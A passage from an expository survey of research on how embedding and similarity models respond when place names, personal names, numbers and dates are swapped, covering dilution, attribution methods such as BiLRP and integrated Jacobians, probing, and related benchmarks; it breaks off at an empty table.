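Even if this swap had been fully reported, the result could have another explanation, called dilution here. The place name is a small part of a long article, and the output of a bi-encoder that averages over all the words may barely change when only a few of them do. According to its specifications, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averages its token vectors in this way, a step known as mean pooling, and then scales the result to length 1.

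It is possible to estimate how large the change can be. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the vectors for the n tokens of an article, so that its embedding before scaling is

e = (t₁ + … + tₙ) / n

Suppose an edit replaces k of these vectors, each with a vector at distance d from the original, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average then moves by at most kd/n, and it moves that far only if all k vectors shift in the same direction.

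Now let θ be the angle between e and the embedding of the other article. The similarity score is cos θ. Any part of the movement that lies along e changes only its length, which the cosine ignores. The part at right angles to e can change θ, but for small movements by no more than about (kd/n) / ‖e‖ radians. Since the cosine changes by about sin θ for each radian, the result is

change in cosine ≤ about (k/n) × (d/‖e‖) × sin θ

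Take an article of 250 tokens in which the place name accounts for four. Suppose that each replacement vector is 1.5 times the length of e away from the original, and that the two articles start with a cosine of 0.9. Then sin θ is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, and the largest possible change is

(4/250) × 1.5 × 0.44 ≈ 0.01

The score would fall from 0.90 to no lower than 0.89. The value 1.5 is only an illustration, but doubling it would still allow a drop of just 0.02. Under the same assumptions, replacing one token in an eight-token headline could change the cosine by about 0.08, so good results on short sentences may not carry over to full articles.

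Dilution and the topic shortcut explain the same high score differently. A model with a topic shortcut has learned to rely on the wrong feature, whereas a model affected by dilution may represent "Lyon" as fully as "flood", but each word has little effect among 250. In both cases the cosine is a poor measure of location, so Goel and Reddy had good reason to use extraction instead of the full text. If the input contains only four place names and an edit replaces all of them, k/n rises from 0.016 to 1, and the limit no longer has any effect.

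This calculation assumes that replacing a word leaves the other token vectors unchanged. But models such as BERT and MiniLM compute each token's vector from the surrounding text, so changing "Lyon" to "Porto" can also change the vectors for "river", "mayor" and "flooded". If most of the 250 vectors shift a little in the same direction, the cosine may fall by far more than 0.01. The surrounding text can also make the effect smaller than calculated. In a report about a flood, the vectors for "Lyon" and "Porto" may be almost the same because both are cities in the same role, so d would be small and the score would change even less.

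The limit also may not hold for a model with a trained output layer, because the formula applies to the cosine. Goel and Reddy's networks took both embeddings as input and could give some directions much more weight than others, so a shift that is negligible in the cosine could change the output a great deal. The limit doesn't apply to cross-encoders, because they don't compare two separate averages.

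A control edit to four words unrelated to the location can help show whether dilution explains a small change. If changing the place has no more effect than changing four incidental words, the model gives no special weight to location. If it has much less effect, the article's length can't be the only reason for the small change.

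## 2023–2024: tracing a similarity score to the words behind it

If a similarity score barely changes after a place swap, either the embedding doesn't represent the place at all, or it does but other content has far more influence on the score. The first problem calls for a different or retrained model, while the second may only need a different way of comparing the embeddings. Researchers have two main tools for telling these problems apart. Attribution divides a score among the words of the two texts, and probing tests whether a simple model can recover a detail from an embedding.

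### Dividing a score among pairs of words

For a model that takes one text, an attribution method scores each word by its contribution to the output. This doesn't work for similarity, because the effect of "Lyon" in one text depends on the words in the other. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) therefore assigns credit to pairs of features, one from each input.

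The simplest case shows why. Suppose a text's embedding is the sum of fixed vectors for its words, and the score is the dot product of the two embeddings (the numerator of the cosine formula). If one text has word vectors u₁, u₂, … and the other has v₁, v₂, …, then

score = (u₁ + u₂ + …) · (v₁ + v₂ + …) = Σᵢⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ

The score sums the dot products of every pair of word vectors, taking one from each text. Let "flood" be (3, 0), "Lyon" (1, 2) and "Porto" (1, −1). Comparing "Lyon flood" with an identical text gives 20, with 9 from "flood" and "flood", 5 from "Lyon" and "Lyon", and 3 from each of the two mixed pairs. Replacing "Lyon" with "Porto" in the second text lowers the score to 14, because the place-name term falls from 5 to −1. The other three terms stay the same.

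In a neural network, words affect one another's vectors, so the score doesn't split up so neatly. Eberle and colleagues' method, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from an output and passes it back through the network layer by layer, giving each unit a share based on its contribution to the layer above. BiLRP does this separately for every entry m of both embeddings. If rᵢₘ is the share of entry m that goes to word i of the first text, and r′ⱼₘ is the share that goes to word j of the second, the credit for the pair is

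Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ rᵢₘ × r′ⱼₘ

Eberle and colleagues also applied BiLRP to images, including scanned illustrations from early astronomy books. An image network gave a high similarity score to two drawings that differed only by a rotation. BiLRP traced the score mainly to parts at the centre or border that hadn't rotated, so the score wasn't good evidence that the network could recognise a rotated pattern. Eberle and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used BiLRP to look for the same kind of error in networks trained without labels.

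### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, took a different approach for bi-encoders, which they call Siamese encoders because the same network embeds both texts. They extended integrated gradients, an attribution method for single inputs, as follows:

1. Choose an uninformative reference for each text. They used a string of padding tokens of the same length, and shifted all embeddings so that the reference's embedding was zero.
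2. Move from the reference to the text in N small steps. At each step, calculate the Jacobian, a table of how fast each embedding entry changes with each input number.
3. Average these tables to get the integrated Jacobian, J.
4. For texts a and b with references rₐ and r_b, calculate the credit for each pair of input numbers:

Aᵢⱼ = (a − rₐ)ᵢ × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (b − r_b)ⱼ

5. Each token has hundreds of input numbers, so add up the credits that belong to the same two tokens.

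With enough steps, the credits add up exactly to the score.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a tiny model takes two numbers for each text: x₁, which is 1 if the text reports a flood, and x₂, which is 1 for Lyon and −1 for Porto. The embedding is a single number, e = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, so the place changes the effect of the event, much as context does in a real model. Between the reference, (0, 0), and the Lyon text, the average rate of change of e is 2.5 for the event and 0.5 for the place. For the Porto text, the averages are 1.5 and 0.5. Each average is then multiplied by its input, which leaves the Lyon values unchanged but makes Porto's place value −0.5 because x₂ is −1. Multiplying each Lyon value by each Porto value gives the credits.

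| First text's feature | Second text's feature | Lyon and Lyon | Lyon and Porto |
|---|---|---|---|
| event | event | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| event | place | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| place | event | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| place | place | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Score** | | **9** | **3** |

Before the swap, the pairs that include the second text's place have a total credit of 1.5 out of 9, yet changing that place lowers the score by 6. The credits compare the text with a blank reference, not with a text about Porto. Some of the place's influence also appears in the credit for the two events, which falls by 2.5 although neither event changed. Swapping a place can therefore have a large effect even when its credit is low.

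On real sentences the results can be easy to interpret. For one pair with a score of 0.82, the method matched "not … good" with "bad" and "coffee" with "coffee". But tracing the score back to the original words took too much computation for the best model, so Möller and colleagues usually stopped at a deep layer, where 50 steps gave an error of about 0.005. By that layer, each word's vector already includes information from the words around it. The method also requires retraining the model with shifted embeddings, so the explanation applies to the adapted model, not the original. Retraining lowered the best model's correlation with human ratings from 87.6 to 85.9.

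Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, reduced the loss from retraining to 0.3 points and added an approximate version for unmodified models. Its credits add up to roughly the score plus 1, and it is unclear how the extra amount is distributed among the word pairs. Opitz and colleagues describe the agreement with the exact version as sufficient, but it depends on the layer and the score. The rank correlation between the two sets of credits was 0.81 at layer eleven for text pairs scoring above 0.75, but only 0.40 at layer nine for those scoring above 0.5. The two versions didn't agree at all for very dissimilar texts. The approximation therefore becomes less reliable in swap tests when an edit successfully lowers the score.

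### Nouns count most

Varying words systematically is a more direct way to find out which ones matter. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, generated 256 sentences such as "The cat quickly vanishes." by combining every subject with every verb, adverb, article and punctuation mark. This made the features statistically independent, unlike in most benchmarks, so the effect of one could not be mistaken for the effect of another. They then used regression to estimate how many standard deviations each shared feature added to the cosine between two sentences.

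| What the sentences share | MPNet, trained for similarity | BERT, averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2.26 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Final punctuation | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Article | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Training for similarity greatly increased the weight of the subject relative to everything else. In sentences that also had an object, sharing both nouns raised MPNet's cosine similarity by 2.98 standard deviations when the nouns kept their roles and by 2.85 when they swapped them. Who did what to whom hardly affected the score, which is consistent with the later finding by Rizwan and colleagues that embedding models handle changed names better than changed relations.

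Place names are nouns, but Nikolaev and Padó found that the nouns with the most influence were the subject and object of the main verb. When they added long descriptions such as "whose photo was in the papers", sharing the description mattered less than half as much as sharing both main nouns. A news report often gives the location in a phrase like "in Lyon", which is neither subject nor object. They didn't test such phrases, so it is uncertain how much swapping a location there would change the similarity score.

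Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, reached a similar conclusion by applying BiLRP to 1,379 ordinary sentence pairs and adding up the credits by part of speech. In Sentence-BERT, noun–noun and noun–verb pairs were among the largest contributors. In BERT without similarity training, the end-of-sentence markers contributed most. Every input contains these markers, so part of that model's score was unrelated to the texts' content.

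On biomedical sentences, Sentence-BERT relied mainly on matching identical or related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". It predicted high similarity well but was less accurate for dissimilar pairs, where a matching topic word can be misleading. For example, a flood report and a copy with Lyon changed to Porto share a topic but describe different floods.

A few nouns do not fully explain every score, so a picture that highlights only the strongest matches can be misleading about an individual score. In Möller and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the top 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Many credits were negative and cancelled others out. To recover the scores to within a standard deviation of 5%, they had to include at least 78% of all pairs.

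### Reading a detail from the embedding

Probing tests whether the embedding contains information about the place, which attribution doesn't establish. A researcher collects texts with known locations, embeds them and trains a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict the location from the embedding alone. If this probe is accurate on new texts, the embedding contains information that predicts the location.

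Probes can also learn shortcuts, such as predicting the place from the topic, so the test texts need to combine topics and places in different ways. If a linear probe fails, the embedding may still hold the information in a form that a linear model can't extract.

Researchers can probe for distances as well as labels. In *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) searched for a part of the embedding space in which the distances between sentences suit a particular task. Later work used a linear probe to look for physical quantities.

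Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the similarity score depends on the detail. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry embedding is 10 for a flood, and the second is 1 for Lyon or −1 for Porto. A probe can always identify the place from the sign of the second entry alone. But the cosine also uses the first entry, which is much larger and the same for both cities. The cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 99/101, or about 0.98, so moving the flood from Lyon to Porto lowers the score by only 0.02.

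### When the embedding contains negation but the score ignores it

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in image search. Models such as CLIP embed pictures and captions in the same space and score each match by similarity. CLIP was good at telling whether an object was in a picture, with an AUROC of 0.88, but it ranked the pictures almost identically for "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", the AUROC was about 0.12, so pictures that contained the unwanted object usually scored higher than those that didn't.

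The word "no" did change the text embedding. To find out whether the change was useful, the team split the query's embedding t into a part that the plain object embeddings could account for and a remainder:

t = t_objects + t_rest

The similarity score is the sum of two scores, one from each part. For "no X", the score from the remainder alone had an AUROC of 0.68, so it tended to be higher for pictures without the object, but the object part outweighed it. When the team multiplied the remainder by increasingly large factors, the AUROC of the summed score rose from 0.12 to about 0.66. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because changing the balance between the two parts changed the ranking.

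"Neither X nor Y" was different because its remainder, with an AUROC of 0.17, usually scored pictures containing the objects higher than pictures without them, so amplifying it couldn't help. The signal in an embedding can therefore be missing or outweighed, or it can consistently push the score the wrong way.

Five versions of CLIP with extra training on negation or word order still had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.19 for "no X". A much simpler method, which uses CLIP to estimate the probability p that the object is present and then ranks by 1 − p, had an AUROC of 0.89. Like Goel and Reddy's extraction of place names, it isolates the relevant detail before making the comparison. The experiments covered only one or two objects per query and compared text with images, so they don't show how often place information is present but outweighed in news embeddings. Using the same split to remove the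 part of each embedding that reflects the topic, then repeating the swap on the rest, could help to find out.

### Planting a shortcut to test the explanation

Attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film-review sentence for which one method ranked the word "eastwood" as the most important, two ranked it as the least important and a fourth put it in the middle. To check such methods against a known answer, they deliberately taught classifiers a shortcut:

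1. Invent tokens that never occur in the dataset.
2. Insert them at random positions in copies of real examples, and set each copy's label according to the tokens. These copies made the training data 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new examples containing the invented tokens. The first should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than guessing.
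5. Apply each attribution method to the first model and check whether the invented tokens come out on top.

The fourth step confirms that the model uses the shortcut. Models trained with the planted data got at least 99.7% of these examples right, compared with 50% for models trained without it. The planted data lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by no more than 0.6 points on average, so a standard test would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

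The table gives results for short film-review sentences. Each figure is the percentage of planted tokens that the method found, counting only its top choice for a single token and its top two for a pair. In the "ordered pair" columns, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads words in order.

| Attribution method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
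|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a word's vector) | 99 | 100 | 95 | 51 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 29 | 31 | 100 | 92 |
| Integrated gradients, with a mask or unknown-word token as reference | 71 | 71 | 100 | 71 |
| LIME (hides random words and fits a linear model to the results) | 98 | 77 | 100 | 85 |

No method was best for both models, and small choices mattered. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its length reduced BERT's single-token result from 99% to about 42%. Integrated Jacobians extend integrated gradients, and both methods guarantee that the credits add up correctly. That doesn't ensure that the most important words get the most credit, since integrated gradients still missed 29% of the planted tokens in BERT.

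These were classifiers of single texts, so the percentages don't carry over directly to similarity models. Vasileiou and Eberle ran a comparable check on similarity by training a BERT-based model to count the nouns that two sentences share. A correct explanation of this model should credit only matching nouns. BiLRP's credits had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.67 for directly comparing the token embeddings and 0.62 for a simpler gradient method. That is encouraging, but matching identical nouns is about the easiest rule to explain. Bastings and colleagues found that an explanation method's success with a simple shortcut often didn't extend to a slightly more complex one.

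Using an attribution to choose the next edit is therefore safer than treating it as the final answer. If it assigns nearly all of the score to words about the flood, a researcher can replace those words, leave the place unchanged and see whether the score falls.

### Marking the words that make two texts differ

Most of these explanations focus on what makes texts similar. *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) instead sets the task of marking phrases that play the same part in two sentences but differ in meaning. Its dataset has 1,000 sentence pairs. An LLM changed one or more phrases in each sentence, and people labelled each change as equivalent ("1980s" and "eighties") or different ("restored" and "destroyed").

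One of their methods, a kind of reverse swap test, takes each phrase from the first sentence, inserts it at every possible position in the second and measures how much the similarity rises. For example, suppose "the bird flies fast over the hill" and "the car rides fast over the hill" have a similarity of 0.6. Replacing "the car rides" with "the bird flies" makes the sentences identical and raises the score to 1, a gain of 0.4. The method divides such gains among the replaced words, gives less weight to longer replacements and marks the words whose total exceeds a threshold.

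The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of marked words that should be marked) and recall (the share of words needing a mark that got one). The maximum is 1.

| Method | All pairs | Pairs with a difference in meaning | Pairs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024 | 0.750 | 0.640 | 0.895 |
| RoBERTa trained on the task | 0.690 | 0.574 | 0.838 |
| Phrase replacement, large commercial embedding model | 0.547 | 0.459 | 0.666 |
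| Phrase replacement, MPNet | 0.469 | 0.423 | 0.529 |
| LIME, MPNet | 0.463 | 0.223 | 0.782 |
| Mark nothing | 0.429 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Mark every word that the other sentence lacks | 0.311 | 0.542 | 0.003 |

On pairs that did differ in meaning, marking every new word worked better than any method based on embeddings. Lozano and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings' weak response to small local changes. Their method can't correct for this. If a model gives "Lyon" and "Porto" nearly the same effect on the score, exchanging them produces no gain, so the method doesn't mark the difference. An unmarked place name could therefore mean that the places match or that the model doesn't respond to the difference.

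Even so, the marks helped with PAWS, the dataset of sentence pairs with high word overlap. Lozano and colleagues first labelled a pair as a paraphrase whenever its cosine exceeded a threshold. They then also required that phrase replacement, using the same embedding model, show no difference in meaning. This raised accuracy from 72.0% to 80.8% for a small MiniLM model and from 79.5% to 86.8% for MPNet, without further training. The models can evidently support finer distinctions than a single cosine provides, but some of the gain may come from the replacement procedure, because it compares the sentences phrase by phrase.

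## 2024–2026: names, places, dates and numbers

Goel and Reddy (2022) concluded that their model's location score depended too little on place names. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, reported that embedding models depend too much on names, including place names. The two findings may concern the same model, since the later study tested 14 models including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Goel and Reddy probably used. As a remedy, Goel and Reddy kept only the place names from each article, while Manchanda and Shivaswamy deleted the names.

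### Same names, different story

Manchanda and Shivaswamy begin with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and gives it food. The second retells the story in other words, with Jelani in place of Alejandro. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and uses it as his food. Of the 14 models, 13 gave the first story a higher cosine with the third than with the second. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the scores were 0.853 with the third and 0.660 with the second. Google's Gemini embedding model ranked the pairs correctly, but by a small margin (0.864 with the second and 0.848 with the third).

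For a fuller test, they put together ten triplets of short paragraphs. Each has a query, a positive text with the same meaning but different names, and a negative text with the same names but a different meaning. They measured AUROC on the original triplets, a version with the same names in all three texts, and a version without names. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Original names | Same names in all three texts | Names deleted |
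|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the original names, every model except Gemini scored between 0.07 and 0.36, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. When the names didn't differ (middle column), the same models separated the two meanings almost perfectly. Their embeddings therefore reflected the plot, but the names outweighed it. This resembles the image-search result for "no X", where the embedding contained a useful signal that had little effect on the score.

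The researchers asked an LLM to remove every name of a person, place or organisation without replacing it. This left fragments such as "quickly ran to the store to buy a cold drink". In that triplet, deletion raised one model's score for the positive text from 0.58 to 0.80 and lowered its score for the negative from 0.69 to 0.47.

The queries share other words with the negative texts besides names. In the triplet about the injured bird, the query's Jaccard similarity is 0.47 with the negative text and 0.21 with the positive. Removing the names changes these to 0.43 and 0.24, so word overlap still favours the wrong text. Yet nearly all the comparisons are correct once the names are removed. The names must therefore have influenced the results much more than their share of the words would suggest.

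Ten triplets is a small sample, and the AUROC also compares texts from different triplets, such as a positive text about rivers with a negative one about a lawyer. The labels are debatable too. One query describes Amazon and Apple as American corporations, and its positive text describes Alibaba and Xiaomi as Chinese ones, which is a similar theme but a different claim. In another triplet, Dr. Alexander treats Sarah's heart condition in the query and operates on her heart in the negative text. Someone searching for Sarah's medical history would want that negative text more than the positive one, which is about two other people.

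### Twenty versions of the same plot

A larger experiment used summaries of films and books, each under 250 words. A program replaced each person's name and each country with a random alternative, using the same replacement throughout a summary. It made 20 versions of each summary, giving 190 pairs to compare. On the film summaries, the average cosine similarity between versions was 0.885 for Gemini and between 0.68 and 0.80 for the other models.

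The nationality a name suggests explains only part of this. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, names from many countries gave an average of 0.731 on book summaries that mentioned no places. Names from a single country gave 0.784 (Spain), 0.757 (France) and 0.750 (India).

Manchanda and Shivaswamy treat any similarity below 1 as bias. That is too strict, because nearly any edit changes an embedding a little. They didn't replace a similar number of other words for comparison, or report the cosine between unrelated plots. Gemini's high average may partly reflect a narrow range of scores, since it gave almost the same score to both pairs of bird stories.

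Deleting names helped less on a more ordinary task, comparing machine-written summaries of news articles with human-written ones. The Spearman correlation with human ratings rose for 13 of the 14 models. It rose from 0.251 to 0.330 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but only from 0.381 to 0.390 for Gemini, and it fell from 0.359 to 0.322 for voyage-3-lite. Summaries of the same article mostly contain the same names, so names are less likely to distort the similarity scores. Deleting names also hides errors where a summary names the wrong person. Manchanda and Shivaswamy acknowledge that their method is unsuitable where identity matters.

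### The same name in a reworded sentence

The influence of a name also depends on the grammar around it. Liu and Penn (2025), in *Similarity, Transformation and the Newly Found Invariance of Influence Functions*, tested this without swapping any names. They compared the embedding of a name, such as "Alexander", with the embeddings of a sentence about him and of the same sentence reworded. If e, b and t are the embeddings of the name, the original sentence and the reworded one, they measured

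cos(e, t) − cos(e, b)

A value of zero would mean that rewording the sentence doesn't change how close it is to the name, a property they call entity invariance. The table gives the median over 50 sentences for all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used Sentence-BERT model.

| Rewording of "Alexander conquered Persia" | Median change |
|---|---|
| Persia, Alexander conquered. | −0.053 |
| Persia was conquered by Alexander. | −0.054 |
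| Conquered Persia, Alexander did. | −0.076 |
| It was Persia that Alexander conquered. | −0.087 |

The changes are small, but they are consistent enough that the differences between the four rewordings are probably not due to chance. Extra words can't explain them all, because the first rewording adds none. This fits Nikolaev and Padó's finding that a noun's influence depends on its role. Swapping a name may therefore have a different effect in "Lyon floods again" than in "Floods return to Lyon", so a researcher should vary the sentence as well as the name.

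### One changed sentence in a longer document

LLMs that rate similarity from a prompt read both texts together, as cross-encoders do. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) measured how much their ratings change when one sentence in a Wikipedia article changes. A program made one of three edits:

- It inserted "not".
- It swapped "and" with "or".
- It replaced one person, place, language or date with another of the same type from elsewhere in the article.

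The altered sentence had zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it, so each document contained 1 to 19 sentences. The surrounding sentences came from either the same article or a random one. Seven models rated the altered document against the unaltered one from 0 to 100. The 7 models, 3 edits, 2 kinds of context and 100 positions made 4,200 combinations, each with at least 100 documents.

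All seven models lowered their ratings most for negation, less for a replaced name or date, and least for edits to "and" or "or". With the original context, the average gap between ratings for the conjunction and negation edits was 37 points for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but 5 or 6 for the three GPT-5.6 models. For a single sentence and its negation, the average rating ranged from 18 to 52 across models.

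Every model gave higher ratings to longer documents. If a rating simply reflected the share of unchanged sentences, it would be

100 × (k − 1) / k

for a document of k sentences, or about 95 for 19 sentences. With the original context, two of the GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged above this line at every length, while GPT-4o was below it at nearly every length. When a negated sentence appeared in a document of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. The effect of length is therefore not limited to models that average word vectors. An LLM may recognise the change and still give a high rating because most of the document is the same.

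Position mattered much less for most models. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 rated documents up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower, respectively, when the change came in the first half, but for the other models the difference was at most about one point with the original context. A swap test with GPT-4o or Gemma 4 should therefore record where the edited words are.

More surprisingly, unrelated surrounding sentences raised the ratings in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and edit, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that a changed sentence can contradict related sentences but not unrelated ones. For example, a sentence edited to deny that O'Hare is busier than Midway conflicts with a description of O'Hare as a major airline hub, but not with a text about the film *Goodfellas*.

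If a location swap changes one "Lyon" to "Porto" but leaves the river and the mayor alone, the new text contradicts itself. A lower rating could then be due to the contradiction rather than to the flood being in a different city. The program in this study changed only one mention, so this probably affected some of its entity results. It also matched entities only by type, so it could have replaced "Caesar" with "Julius Caesar", which refers to the same person.

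The team also compared documents with exact copies of themselves. With ordinary prompts, Gemma scored these pairs at 100 more than 99% of the time. Another prompt asked Gemma to break each document into short factual statements, and a program calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two lists. Identical documents averaged only 58, because Gemma listed different statements each time. An edited pair outscored an identical one of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons, not far from the 50% expected if the edits had no effect. Scoring a text against itself is an easy way to catch this problem before a swap test.

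### Why 2.5 metres can be closer to 7.5 than to 3

With names, it is often unclear how similar two texts should be. Measurements have a right answer, since 2 metres is closer to 3 metres than to 7. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on short phrases giving a length, mass, volume or time. For each phrase, they ranked the others by cosine and by true distance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is

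τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Multiplied by 100, it averaged 35.8 across the models, and the best reached 50.3. In other words, the average model ordered about 68% of pairs correctly and the best about 75%, when guessing would give 50%. Size didn't help consistently. The three versions of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored 38.4, 39.5 and 37.2.

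In two popular models that the paper examines closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", and the same happened with kilograms, litres and seconds. The first two phrases look alike because both numbers end in ".5". To test whether spelling was responsible, Opitz and Michail took 100 random numbers and compared the cosines with numerical distance and with Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. They also calculated Levenshtein distance on word fragments. In 19 of the 24 models, the cosine followed spelling more closely than numerical value. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the correlations were 47.6 with spelling and 11.7 with value. The exceptions included all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 21.0 and 28.1.

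The embeddings might still contain the values in a form that cosine doesn't use, so the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the distance between two measurements from the differences between their embeddings. On new pairs, the average τ rose only from 33.4 to 36.4. One model gained 12 points, but five did worse than with plain cosine, so the probe may not have extracted everything a linear model could. Still, the small average gain makes it unlikely that cosine's poor use of the embeddings is the main explanation. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) also concludes that embeddings lose numerical detail, both in older encoders and in LLM-based models.

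In a swap test, the number of digits changed can therefore be a misleading measure of how much the meaning changed. Changing a death toll from 99 to 100 replaces every digit, while changing it from 100 to 900 replaces only one. A model that relies on spelling could lower its similarity score more for the first edit, even though the second changes the death toll far more.

Whether similarity scores should reflect quantities depends on the task. Opitz and Michail point out that matching by spelling can be useful for product codes, version numbers and dates. But a model meant to measure whether texts mean the same thing should at least rate "2 kilometers" closer to "2000 meters" than to "2 meters".

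### Dates that the text leaves out

Dates have the problems of both names and numbers. *The Other Mind* (2025) embedded every year from 1525 to 2524 with three current models and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. The models placed years in the distant past close together, and did the same with years in the distant future. Changing a date by 50 years may therefore move the score much less for a text about the 1500s than for one about the 1900s.

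Most of the recent tests of date sensitivity come from search. *TempRetriever* (2025) notes that common search encoders don't represent time explicitly, which matters for a question about the US president's policies in 2022 rather than now. The benchmark *TEMPO* (2026) includes documents on the right topic but from the wrong period, so a system can't succeed by matching topic alone.

Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, separate the two kinds of similarity. They define temporal similarity as how well the times in two texts agree, whatever the texts are about. To create training labels, they convert each date or period into a range of days, then into a bell curve with the same mean and variance. A single day gives a narrow curve and a year a wide one. For curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

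D = ½ ln(σ₂² / σ₁²) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

and the similarity is 1 / (1 + D). Unlike cosine, this depends on which text comes first. Going from a day in the middle of 2020 to the whole of 2020 gives about 0.16, while the reverse gives about 0.00001. The formula treats a day as compatible with the year that contains it, but penalises the reverse. A small network learns to reproduce the order of these similarities from text, and the final search score is a weighted average of its output and the usual cosine.

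The table shows the effect on two tests with four encoders. The figures are mean reciprocal ranks. A search scores 1 if the first result is right, 1/2 if the first right result is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

| Encoder | TimeQA, cosine only | TimeQA, with time score | TS-Retriever, cosine only | TS-Retriever, with time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.301 | 0.504 | 0.390 | 0.560 |
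| BGE-large | 0.296 | 0.530 | 0.715 | 0.794 |
| E5-base | 0.333 | 0.534 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Mistral | 0.406 | 0.536 | 0.754 | 0.824 |

In TimeQA, the candidate passages come from a single article and differ mainly in the period they cover, so topic does little to separate them. The time score alone reached 0.459, higher than any of the four encoders without it. On TS-Retriever, which also mixes similar documents about different times, E5-base did well on its own while MPNet did poorly, so it would be too broad to say that embedding models ignore dates. On TempReason, adding the time score put fewer of the right passages in the top five for all four encoders, and a rule-based date reader worked better.

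Training on swapped dates can also help. TSContriever, an earlier search model that Hassani and colleagues use for comparison, was trained on questions with changed dates, paired with unchanged passages. On TS-Retriever, its first result was right for 58.6% of questions, compared with 17.7% for the general model it started from.

News reports often say "on Tuesday" or "last month" and leave the reader to work out the date. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) describes writing the missing dates back into articles before searching them. In many of the settings tested, this improved results for questions about a particular time. Missing dates also affect date-swap tests. If the year appears only in an article's publication data, editing the text can't change it, so an unchanged score doesn't show whether the model uses dates.

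### The same event, the same story or the same topic

Researchers have to decide what a similarity score should measure before they can call it an error when the score stays the same after an edit. It could measure whether two reports describe the same event, such as one flood in Lyon, whether they belong to the same story, which might also include the rescue work and a later inquiry, or whether they just share a topic, such as floods in general.

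*News Déjà Vu* (Franklin, Silcock and colleagues, 2024) presents a search tool that takes a modern article and finds historical ones that resemble it. For a 2023 report on OpenAI's plans for dealing with the dangers of AI, it found a 1950 report that a new "mechanical brain" might make people obsolete. The tool first hides all the names in both articles, because two reports from different centuries rarely involve the same people. Changing a place name, such as "Lyon" to "Porto", should not lower its similarity score.

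They started with a model that detects copies of the same news agency report and trained it further to give high scores to articles about the same news story, as grouped by the news site AllSides. On pairs from the new task, its F1 score was 64.8 before the extra training and 92.4 after. A model that works well for one definition of similarity can thus do poorly on another, even within news.

For the negative pairs, Franklin and colleagues chose articles that AllSides listed under neither the same story nor the same topic. The model therefore never had to separate different stories on one topic, as an event matcher must, so the 92.4 doesn't show that it can distinguish two floods. This choice of pairs suits their tool, which is meant to find parallels. In 85.7% of 350 randomly chosen cases, the modern article and its closest historical match had the same main topic.

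For each purpose, the table shows how a model should respond when the second text is an edited copy that moves a flood from Lyon to Porto, and when it is a later report on the Lyon inquiry.

| Purpose | Flood moved to Porto | Later report on the Lyon inquiry |
|---|---|---|
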